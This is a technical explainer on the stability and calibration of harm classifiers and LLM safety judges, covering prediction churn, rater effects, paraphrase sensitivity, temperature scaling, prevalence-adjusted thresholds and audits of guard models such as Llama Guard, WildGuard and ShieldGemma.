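With two possible labels, two versions of a classifier disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Their disagreement rate is therefore at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a 90% accurate classifier and a 91% accurate replacement, which can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases.

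The disagreements may also be concentrated among borderline requests. If 200 of the 1,000 requests are borderline and all the mistakes fall among them, two 95% accurate versions could disagree on half of those 200. A release note could correctly list accuracy as unchanged at 95%, but many security trainers would get a different answer from before.

### Prediction churn and the luck of the seed

*Prediction churn* is the share of cases whose label changes from one trained version to another. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) describes how retraining the same model on the same examples can produce different predictions, because training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in a random order. A *random seed* is the number that determines both.

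Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how changing the random seed affects the classification of toxic speech. They trained one model 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. For 34% of texts, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed. They repeated the test with another model and kept 16 versions, at least two of which disagreed for 24% of texts.

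These figures grow with the number of versions compared. For a company replacing one model with another, the more relevant figure is the average disagreement between two versions, which was 8.3% of texts in the first test and 6.9% in the second. On the average disputed text, about 14% of the versions assigned one label and 86% the other. Gomez and colleagues compare the process to a judge flipping a coin, but these odds are far from even.

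The models were also much weaker than current ones, and the researchers chose difficult texts. On three of the four main datasets, the published model was right only 58 to 68% of the time. A more accurate classifier should have less room to vary. Two findings probably matter more than the exact percentages. Versions disagreed more on texts that had divided human raters, which suggests that seeds affect borderline cases most. But they also disagreed on some texts that people had labelled unanimously, so a model's label can change with the seed even when the case isn't borderline.

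### Testing a new version against the old one

To see what an update does, a team can run both versions on a fixed set of requests with agreed labels, and count the changes separately for clear and borderline ones. For example:

| Requests | Number | Acceptable → harmful | Harmful → acceptable | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly acceptable | 500 | 4 | 1 | 1% |
| Clearly harmful | 200 | 1 | 2 | 1.5% |
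| Borderline | 300 | 42 | 12 | 18% |

Overall, 6.2% of labels changed, but among borderline requests 18% did. The new version is also stricter, flagging 30 more borderline requests than the old one. The two clearly harmful requests that it now passes need attention first. For the rest, the team can compare each changed label with the agreed one. If each version is right on 31 of the 62 changed labels, the two are equally accurate.

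Counting disagreements by direction can also show whether one classifier is stricter than another. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agreed in 186 of 200 cases on whether a model had refused. The 14 disagreements split seven and seven, which the paper cites as evidence that WildGuard isn't biased relative to Llama Guard 3. The split is reasonable evidence against a large bias, but 14 cases are too few to rule out a moderate one. An equal split would not be surprising even if one direction were twice as common as the other overall.

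The team then needs to trace the changes to their causes:

| Possible cause | How to check | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | See whether a new ruling or category covers the request | The guideline now treats getting past spam filters as suspicious |
| Threshold | Compare the scores, then adjust the new threshold until both versions flag the same share | The email scores 0.48 both times, but the cut-off fell from 0.50 to 0.45 |
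| Training data | Retrain the old model on the new labels, using several seeds | Raters relabelled 400 similar emails |
| Randomness | Retrain the old model on its old data with new seeds, or run an LLM judge again | The label changes with no other difference |

Rules and thresholds are worth checking first, because neither check requires retraining. The randomness check gives a baseline for everything else. If retraining the old model changes 10% of its borderline labels, the team should expect about 30 of the 54 borderline changes from chance. The team can't tell which 30, but random changes should split fairly evenly between harmful and acceptable, so chance doesn't explain why 42 requests became harmful and only 12 became acceptable.

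Retraining a classifier once can also show which requests are at risk of getting a different label in later versions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) ranked predictions by whether they changed when a second model was trained on a resampled version of the data. On all eight chemistry datasets tested, this predicted later changes better than a single model's own uncertainty did. If the same holds for harm labels, a team could send the requests whose labels changed to a human reviewer, including some that the current model labels confidently.

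### Reducing churn without freezing mistakes

One way to reduce churn is to train the new model partly on the old model's scores, a method called *distillation*. If *y* is the rater's label (1 for harmful, 0 for acceptable) and *p* is the old model's score, the training target can be

target = (1 − *w*)*y* + *wp*

where *w* is the weight on the old model. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proved that training this way is equivalent to training with an explicit limit on churn. It also performed strongly against other methods on a wide range of datasets.

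The drawback appears when the old model was wrong. Suppose it scored the training email 0.9, and raters now label the email acceptable under a new boundary ruling. At a cut-off of 0.5, setting *w* to 0.4 gives a target of 0.36, and the new model learns to let the email through. Setting *w* to 0.6 gives a target of 0.54, and the model learns to keep blocking it. A team could avoid this by setting *w* to 0 for requests covered by a changed rule and using distillation for the rest.

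*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) proposes keeping both versions of a classifier and combining their predictions. It argues that a single model must trade consistency with its past predictions against learning from new data. The method reduced churn more than the alternatives tested on images, text and tables, and needed less computation than running a large group of models. But the old version still affects the combined prediction, so its outdated labels can persist here too.

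A team can also take a majority vote among several retrained models, but as with raters, a vote helps little when the models split evenly. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing* instead softens each training label according to the labels of similar examples, so that the model makes less confident predictions where those labels conflict.

### Eight model releases and two panels of raters

When people score the outputs, a difference between versions can also come from the people. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them including images, to four models and later to their successors. Raters scored the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings in all. The *attack success rate* is roughly the share of ratings above 1:

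| Older → newer model | Attack success rate | Rated mildly harmful | Rated moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 4% → 14% | 15% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 11% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 9% → 11% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 8% → 7% | 31% → 27% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable while the other two families improved slightly. For GPT, however, the increase came entirely from "mildly harmful" ratings, and more serious ratings became rarer. Raters disagreed most often about whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful, so a change of raters could affect that distinction most.

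Seventeen people scored the older models and twelve scored the newer ones. The analysis includes 29 raters in total, so apparently nobody scored both. The statistical model adjusts for each rater's severity, but when no rater scored both generations, it can't fully separate the effect of a stricter second panel from that of more harmful models.

The four families' rates moved in different directions. A second panel that was uniformly stricter or more lenient would have moved them all the same way, so at least some of the models probably did change. The size of each change is still uncertain. If the second panel was stricter and this raised every rate by eight points, GPT didn't change and Pixtral improved by 15 points. If it was more lenient and this lowered every rate by seven points, Pixtral didn't change and GPT got worse by 15.

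One difference is too large to plausibly come from the raters. They marked standard refusals in 63% of ratings for GPT-4o, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. This fits OpenAI's move from refusing requests towards giving safe replies. The harm scale can't show this change because it scores both refusals and harmless answers as 1.

The second panel could have separated the causes by also rating a random sample of the older models' stored responses, mixed in with the new ones. If they had found harm in 24% of GPT-4o's responses, compared with the first panel's 19%, then five of the eight points would have come from the change of raters and three from the change of model.

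### The same meaning in different words

The same version of a classifier can make conflicting decisions about paraphrases of the same text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on chatbot responses and their paraphrases. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, perhaps because the second contains the word "unsafe".

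The study counted how often at least one paraphrase changed a response's label. This happened for 24 to 83% of the responses that a model first scored between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the model, but for less than 1% of those it scored as confidently safe. Confidently unsafe responses were surprisingly unstable, at 36 to 75%, though round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that some models had very few of them. The study reworded responses rather than requests, so it doesn't show how often rewording the request for a training email would change its label.

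To make the models steadier, Pinneri and Louizos trained each one to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. When that target was the paraphrases' average score, the models became very consistent, partly because they called almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A more cautious target, which usually leaned towards the lower safety scores in each group of paraphrases, reduced the variation by about 58% and raised accuracy slightly on average.

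The improvement was less reliable for styles the models had not trained on, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian model, label changes became less common among unsafe responses but more common among ambiguous and safe ones. Consistent labels are also little evidence of accuracy. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma model changed its label for an average of 6.5% of responses across the three groups, but it was right on only 49% of a separate safety test.

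### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

An LLM judge has another source of inconsistency, because a team may send it many requests in one conversation to save money. The conversation then contains the judge's earlier verdicts each time it makes a new one. *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"; Temkit, 2026) tested whether those earlier verdicts affect new ones, using 12 models and 84,088 calls.

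Each model answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals, such as "Is this comment appropriate?" It saw each item alone, and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. It answered ten times under each condition. The earlier answers shifted the later ones by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty, so splitting a long batch into shorter ones wouldn't help much.

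The effect was larger when the model's answers already varied. The average shift was 13.5 points when its ten answers without any history were divided, compared with 4.1 points when all ten were the same. On a standardised scale, which accounts for how much the shifts vary, the effects were 0.36 and 0.15.

These unsure cases weren't always the ones a person would call borderline. For items that Temkit had written to be ambiguous, models gave the same answer all ten times in 79% of cases. Getting the same label each time therefore doesn't show that a request is clear.

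The result is weaker for content moderation, the task closest to screening requests. The average shift was about three points, and the margin of error just includes zero once it allows for there being only 21 comments. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Temkit reports that histories generally pushed models towards "no", even when the earlier answers were balanced. But a follow-up on code review measured the probability of "yes" directly in two models and found that it rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

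The remedy is the same whichever way the labels shift. Temkit recommends giving the model each item in a new conversation that contains only the guideline and the request. Unlike a human rater, who remembers earlier requests, the model can then label each one without having seen any others. If a team has to use batches, Temkit suggests mixing items that will probably get "yes" with items that will probably get "no", and expecting some shift anyway.

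### Judges that ignore a new rule

A judge can also be too consistent, giving the same verdict when it should change. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including three guard models, for this problem.

In one test, the judges received prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, with or without an explanation of the unfamiliar term. The explanations raised average F1 by 0.06, though some judges gained more and one got slightly worse. Explanations of regional terms in four other languages gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret them. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. This is mostly how a good judge should behave, since a note explaining simulated phishing should affect a judge's decision only if it can't already interpret the term.

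Changing the policy worked less well. One new policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a harmful topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no written policy as with the original one, which suggests that they had been relying on what they learned in training.

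The judges could understand unusual rules. Most correctly applied a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, although the Claude models and one other still called 15 to 45% of some harmful prompts unsafe. The judges adapted more than twice as well to the changed policies when the researchers kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2".

The new policies were extreme, and a model might follow a modest ruling on borderline cases more readily than an instruction to treat all talk of self-harm as safe. Developers may also want a judge model to resist some changes, since one that accepts any redefinition of harm would be easy to misuse. Still, the results add to the doubt that models that agree closely, as in the Cisco comparison, are following the guideline.

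A team can check this by giving the judge two versions of its own guideline. If version 1.0 bans all phishing emails and version 1.1 allows them for staff training, the judge should change its verdict on the training emails and keep its verdict on the request about the neighbour's bank password. If it doesn't do both, the team could try neutral label names.

### Judges with an assigned ideology

Some instructions that contain no rule about harm still affect a judge's decisions. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models take a political questionnaire while playing characters from short descriptions. For each model, they picked 400 characters with extreme results and had the model judge hateful content as each one.

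Giving the models a character to play hardly changed average accuracy for most of them. One went from 80.8% to 81.3%. Flagging rates did shift, however, and Llama-3.1-70B flagged 36.7% of statements when playing left-wing libertarians and 31.5% when playing right-wing authoritarians. Its characters also agreed more with others of the same ideology, with an average kappa of 0.88 within groups and 0.84 between them.

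The split was wider on posts attacking political groups, where the kappas were 0.58 and 0.41. All these posts were labelled hateful in the dataset, but the model flagged more of the attacks on its character's own side. Playing left-wing characters, it flagged 70% of the attacks on liberals and 63% of those on right-wingers. Playing right-wing characters, it flagged 51% of the attacks on liberals and 76% of those on right-wingers.

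The researchers chose extreme characters to make differences visible. Few teams would give a judge a political identity, but a team might well begin its instructions with "You are a strict safety officer" in one version and "You are a helpful reviewer" in the next. The study didn't test such roles. It would be sensible to keep the role fixed when comparing versions, and to count any change to it as a change of classifier.

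### When a verdict should change

A judge that never changes its verdict would pass every test of stability, but it might ignore a relevant fact or a changed rule. Making it more responsive has a cost too, because it may then react to things that shouldn't matter. A useful test includes both kinds of change:

| Change | Should the label for the training email change? |
|---|---|
| The user adds that the email is for their landlord | Yes, to harmful |
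| A new guideline allows emails for staff training | Yes, to acceptable, if the old one banned them |
| The user asks for the same thing in other words | No |
| The judge has just called ten other requests harmful | No |
| The judge's instructions give it a political outlook | No |
| The team retrains the classifier with another seed | No |

The team can then report how often the label changes when it should and when it shouldn't. Suppose one judge changes 30% of the labels that should change and 2% of those that shouldn't, while another changes 90% and 8%. The second is probably the better choice for a team that revises its guideline, even though the first scores better on any measure of stability. Fresh contexts and repeated runs can prevent some of the second judge's unnecessary changes, whereas rerunning the first would mostly repeat its outdated labels.

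## Calibrating scores and setting thresholds

Most guard models produce a score before they produce a label. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the team running it can look up the probability it assigned to each word. If it assigned 0.54 to "unsafe" and 0.06 to "safe", with the rest spread over other words, the score for harm is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9. The guard flags any request that scores above a chosen *threshold*, often 0.5. Two guards can be equally uncertain about the training email and still treat it differently, because the same score can mean different things in each.

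### Measuring calibration

A guard is *calibrated* if its scores match how often requests are labelled "harmful", so that 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 have that label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident, and that larger ones tended to be worse. The paper suggests this is because a network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

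Suppose a team tests a guard on 500 requests, half of them harmful:

| Score | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 21 | 42% | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0.20 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of requests that are harmful at each score. A calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. This guard's points lie above the diagonal at low scores and below it at high scores, so the guard is overconfident.

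*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of requests in each group:

ECE = Σ (requests in group / all requests) × |share harmful − average score|

This guard's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.184. Most published studies group requests by the model's confidence in the label it assigned, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "acceptable". Grouping this guard's requests that way gives the same ECE.

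The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. This guard's Brier score is 0.252. A guard that gave every request 0.5 would be useless, but its Brier score would be slightly better, at 0.25, and its ECE would be 0. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a guard can tell harmful requests from acceptable ones. The Brier score improves both when a guard separates them better and when its scores are better calibrated.

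A third measure, *negative log-likelihood*, is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. It penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. If the guard flags an acceptable request with a score of 0.6, the penalty is 0.92. If the score is 0.99, the penalty is 4.6. The Brier penalties for the same mistakes are 0.36 and 0.98.

Easy cases can hide poor calibration on borderline ones, just as they can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose a guard scores 950 clear requests perfectly but gives 0.9 to 50 borderline ones, of which only 30 are harmful. Its scores on the borderline requests are 0.3 too high, but the expected calibration error (ECE) for all 1,000 is only 0.015. The team should calculate a separate figure for borderline requests, using enough of them to get a precise estimate. If 70% of 200 requests scored at 0.9 are harmful, that percentage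 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 20 requests, the margin would be about 20 points.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. *Temperature scaling* converts each score *p* to log-odds, divides by a number *T*, and converts the result back:

new log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*

The team tries different values of *T* on labelled requests that the guard has not trained on and keeps the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. A value above 1 makes the scores less extreme.

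For the guard in the table, dividing the log-odds by 2.5 works well. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, which becomes 0.88 after dividing and converts back to a score of about 0.71. This is close to the 70% of requests with that original score that were harmful.

| Original score | Score after scaling | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 58% |
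| 0.9 | 0.71 | 70% |

The ECE falls from 0.184 to 0.006, and the Brier score from 0.252 to 0.217. Real scores rarely fit this neatly.

Scaling keeps the requests in the same order. It also leaves every decision at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, because 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Other thresholds have to change to produce the same decisions. A score of 0.8 becomes about 0.64, so a team that used to flag everything above 0.8 needs a new threshold of 0.64. If it keeps the 0.8 threshold, the guard will flag only requests that used to score above 0.97 and will let through a training email that used to score 0.9.

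Temperature scaling can't correct a guard whose scores are consistently too high or too low. If only 20% of the requests scored at 0.5 are harmful, those requests will still score 0.5 after scaling. An older method, *Platt scaling*, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can shift all the scores up or down and change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5.

### Two meanings of 0.6

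Calibration compares scores with labels, so the result depends on whose labels the team uses. A score of 0.6 for the training email could mean a 60% chance that the official label is "harmful", or that 60% of raters would call it harmful. These can be very different. Suppose that 60% of raters would flag the email when asked for their own view:

| What the score predicts | Calibrated score for the email |
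|---|---|
| The label from one rater picked at random | 0.60 |
| The majority label from three raters | 0.65 |
| The majority label from nine raters | 0.73 |
| The majority label from 101 raters | 0.98 |
| The guideline's label, if a boundary ruling allows such emails | Close to 0 |

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the raters' split on every item would always pick the majority label, so its accuracy would be 100%. But its average confidence would be only about 75%, because people disagreed so often. Measured against majority labels, its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a real model that matched the raters far less closely.

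Baan and colleagues suggest comparing the score with the raters' split on each item instead. With two labels, the error is the difference between the score and the share of raters who applied the label, so a score of 0.9 for the training email would be off by 0.3. Temperature scaling cut the real model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the raters' split only from 0.26 to 0.22.

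A temperature fitted to majority labels tends to be too low. If 70% of raters call a group of requests harmful, the majority label is "harmful" for every one of them, and the fit pushes their scores towards 1. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared different labels for fitting the temperature, and measured ECE against the labels of individual raters:

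| Labels used to fit the temperature | ECE, photographs | ECE, pairs of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Majority label | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| One randomly chosen rater's label per item | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| All raters' labels | 1.5% | 3.2% |

Calibrating on one rater's label per item worked as well as using every rater's label, because across thousands of items the individual labels still reflect how raters split. A team that wants its scores to show how many raters would object can therefore calibrate with one label per item, provided it has stored individual labels. None of these datasets was about harmful requests, though the reasoning doesn't depend on the subject.

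*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) tries to adjust a classifier trained on majority labels towards the spread of raters' judgements. For hate speech, it trained a separate small model to imitate each rater who had labelled more than 2,000 items, but few teams have that many labels from one person.

The share of raters who vote "harmful" also can't be used as the probability that the official label is "harmful". *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) points out that a 60% vote is calibrated only if the winning answer is correct 60% of the time. If a guideline's author reviewed 100 requests that 60% of raters had called harmful and found that 90 were harmful under the rules, the vote share would have understated the probability of a "harmful" label by 30 percentage points.

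Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard to estimate from the first few words of a model's reply how likely the finished reply is to be unsafe. To make the training targets, they had the model finish each reply 16 times and counted how many versions a judge model called unsafe. A score of 0.6 from this guard means an estimated 60% chance that the finished reply will be unsafe, even if raters might agree completely about every finished version.

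For a filter that applies a written guideline, the score should normally predict the guideline's label. The share of raters who label a request harmful is more useful for finding requests that need a new ruling. A team can keep both numbers, as long as it doesn't apply a threshold chosen for one to the other.

### When harmful requests are rare

A score can also lose its meaning when the guard moves from a test set to ordinary traffic. Suppose that a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, but only 1% of real requests are. If the guard gives that score to the same share of harmful requests as before, and to the same share of acceptable ones, the result is:

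| 10,000 requests | Harmful, scored 0.9 | Acceptable, scored 0.9 | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 50% harmful | 450 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 90% |
| Traffic, 1% harmful | 9 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 8% |

The guard is no worse at telling the requests apart. There are simply far more acceptable requests for it to get wrong. The general correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in the test set)

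For a score of 0.9, this gives odds of 9 × (1/99) / 1, or about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. A score would have to be 0.99 to mean an even chance of harm in this traffic.

The correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. Test sets often include acceptable requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, and these are rarer in ordinary traffic. A request that scores 0.9 might then have more than an 8% chance of being harmful. The safest check is to label a random sample of recent traffic, plus extra high-scoring requests, because the random sample alone would contain too few of them to judge.

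Often the team doesn't know the prevalence of harmful requests in advance. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for testing 13 guard models at a standard threshold of 0.5. The score from the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, is a probability only if harmful and acceptable requests are equally common.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Once scores are calibrated for real traffic, a team can set a threshold by comparing the two kinds of mistake. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

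*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is twenty times as bad, as in the earlier example of scammers and security trainers, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05.

The figure of 0.05 applies to the probability of harm in real traffic. The same policy needs a very different number if the guard's scores mean something else:

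| What the score means | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Chance of harm in traffic where 1% of requests are harmful | 0.05 |
| Chance of harm in a half-harmful test set | 0.83 |
| Raw score of a guard that needs a temperature of 2.5 to be calibrated on that test set | 0.98 |

Teams can't copy a threshold from one classifier to another, because the same probability of harm can produce different scores. Suppose guard A is calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, while guard B is overconfident on that set and needs a temperature of 2.5 to correct it. If the training email has a 70% chance of being harmful on that set, guard A scores it 0.70 and guard B scores it 0.89. At a threshold of 0.8, guard A lets the email through and guard B blocks it, although both scores correspond to the same 70% chance. Retraining a guard can change its scores in the same way, so the team should fit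 a new temperature and check the threshold after every update.

In results from Lek and colleagues, ShieldGemma 2B scored 91 out of 100 on one set of replies for ranking unsafe replies above safe ones, averaged over all thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was only 26. NemoGuard scored 98 for ranking and 92 for F1. ShieldGemma probably gave few of the unsafe replies a score above 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them.

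A team that can't calibrate two guards can run both on the same acceptable requests and choose thresholds that give them the same false-alarm rate. This makes the guards equally strict overall, but they may still block different trainers.

### Audits of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Every model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 10%, which they describe as typically considered poor. WildGuard had the lowest error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Of the models they examined closely, most gave the majority of their answers with 90 to 100% confidence.

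Calibration also varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on prompts disguised to get past safety measures, but its ECE on those prompts was 34.9%. A team therefore can't rely on a calibration figure from someone else's test set, even if the guard is accurate.

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores by fitting each model's temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applying it to all the other datasets. The gains were small. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

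Another method, *contextual calibration*, needs no labels. It measures the guard's bias on a blank input and adjusts all its scores to compensate. On prompts, this lowered ECE for five of the six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. It also made several guards much worse on responses.

Lek and colleagues changed how the guard works instead of correcting its scores. Most guards read the text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its score depends on which assumption lets it predict the hidden words better. Because every hidden word contributes, one alarming phrase should have less influence. When the researchers revealed prompts a little at a time, other guards often jumped to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit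 card details", while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually.

| Guard | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4's ECE and Brier score are unremarkable, but its negative log-likelihood is more than three times that of any other guard in the table. This suggests that it sometimes gives wrong answers with near-total confidence. Lek and colleagues also counted wrong answers given with over 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard made relatively few, while strong classifiers such as Qwen3Guard made considerably more. These errors are a particular problem because a team that sends only uncertain requests to human reviewers will never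 see them.

LLaDA-Guard isn't always better calibrated. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE was 16%, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard also takes more computation than predicting one word, because by default it repeats the hiding and predicting three times under each assumption.

### Safety-Flag

Calibration doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026), a benchmark, measured calibration and the kind of mistake on the same items. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and had every model either flag each item or leave it alone. The seven benchmarks cover harmful prompts and replies, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, disguised attacks, toxic dialogue, hateful statements about groups, and everyday moral judgements.

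| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE before scaling | Temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 |

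Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo was also among the best calibrated before scaling, so a team that chose a model by its expected calibration error (ECE) could have picked OLMo despite its misses.

All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, far more than in the audit by Liu and colleagues. The difference probably comes largely from how the two studies fitted the temperature. Hu fitted it on half of the items and tested it on the other half, which came from the same mix of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and applied it to others. A team should fit the temperature on labelled requests from its own traffic.

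Scaling didn't change any of the false-alarm or miss rates, because the models' decisions stayed the same. Moving a model's threshold would change these rates, but the benchmark reports each model's results only at its default threshold.

The five models in the main ranking are small and old, with 7 to 9 billion parameters and release dates of 2024 or earlier. Hu lists Qwen2.5-32B separately because its runs used mixed numerical precision. Two more recent models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, made few false alarms (6% and 10%) but missed 25% and 19% of the harmful items. The exact rates for the older models are a poor guide to current systems, but both kinds of mistake still need to be measured.

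Whether a model flagged too much or too little also depended partly on which letter meant "flag". In the standard version, answer A meant "flag" and answer B meant "do not flag". Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks, and in four of the twelve cases the model went from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. Some of a model's apparent strictness is therefore a preference for one letter. On the moral judgements, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Llama still flagged too much, but its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%.

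Hu also tested four dedicated guards, leaving out the moral judgements. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policies cover few kinds of harm. WildGuard had a better balance, with 13% false alarms and 11% misses, though its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

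To choose between models, Hu combines the two rates into one cost:

cost per request = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the prevalence and λ is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. With 10,000 requests, a prevalence of 1% and λ = 20, the rates above give:

| Filter | Acceptable requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
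| Llama Guard 3 | 475 | 34.5 | 1,165 |
| WildGuard | 1,297 | 10.9 | 1,515 |
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,841 | 8.7 | 2,015 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 970 | 54.1 | 2,052 |

The benchmarks contain many harmless items meant to look suspicious, so ordinary requests should set off fewer false alarms. These figures, which would make two of the models worse than having no filter, are therefore too pessimistic. But when harm is rare, expected loss still depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Llama Guard 3 therefore has the lowest expected loss here, even though it misses three times as many harmful requests as WildGuard. Of the filters in the table, WildGuard would have the lowest expected loss at a prevalence of 5%, and Qwen2.5-32B at 50%.

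### Sending uncertain requests to people

A team can have the guard pass requests with low scores, block those with high scores, and send the rest to a person. It can set both limits by assigning a loss to each type of error and to each review. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 20, and a review 0.2, and reviewers are always right. Passing a request then has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if its chance of being harmful is below 1%, and blocking it does if the chance is above 80%. Requests between those limits should go to a person.

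Hu tested a simpler version by ranking each model's answers by confidence and setting aside the less confident half for review:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half | Error rate on the half sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
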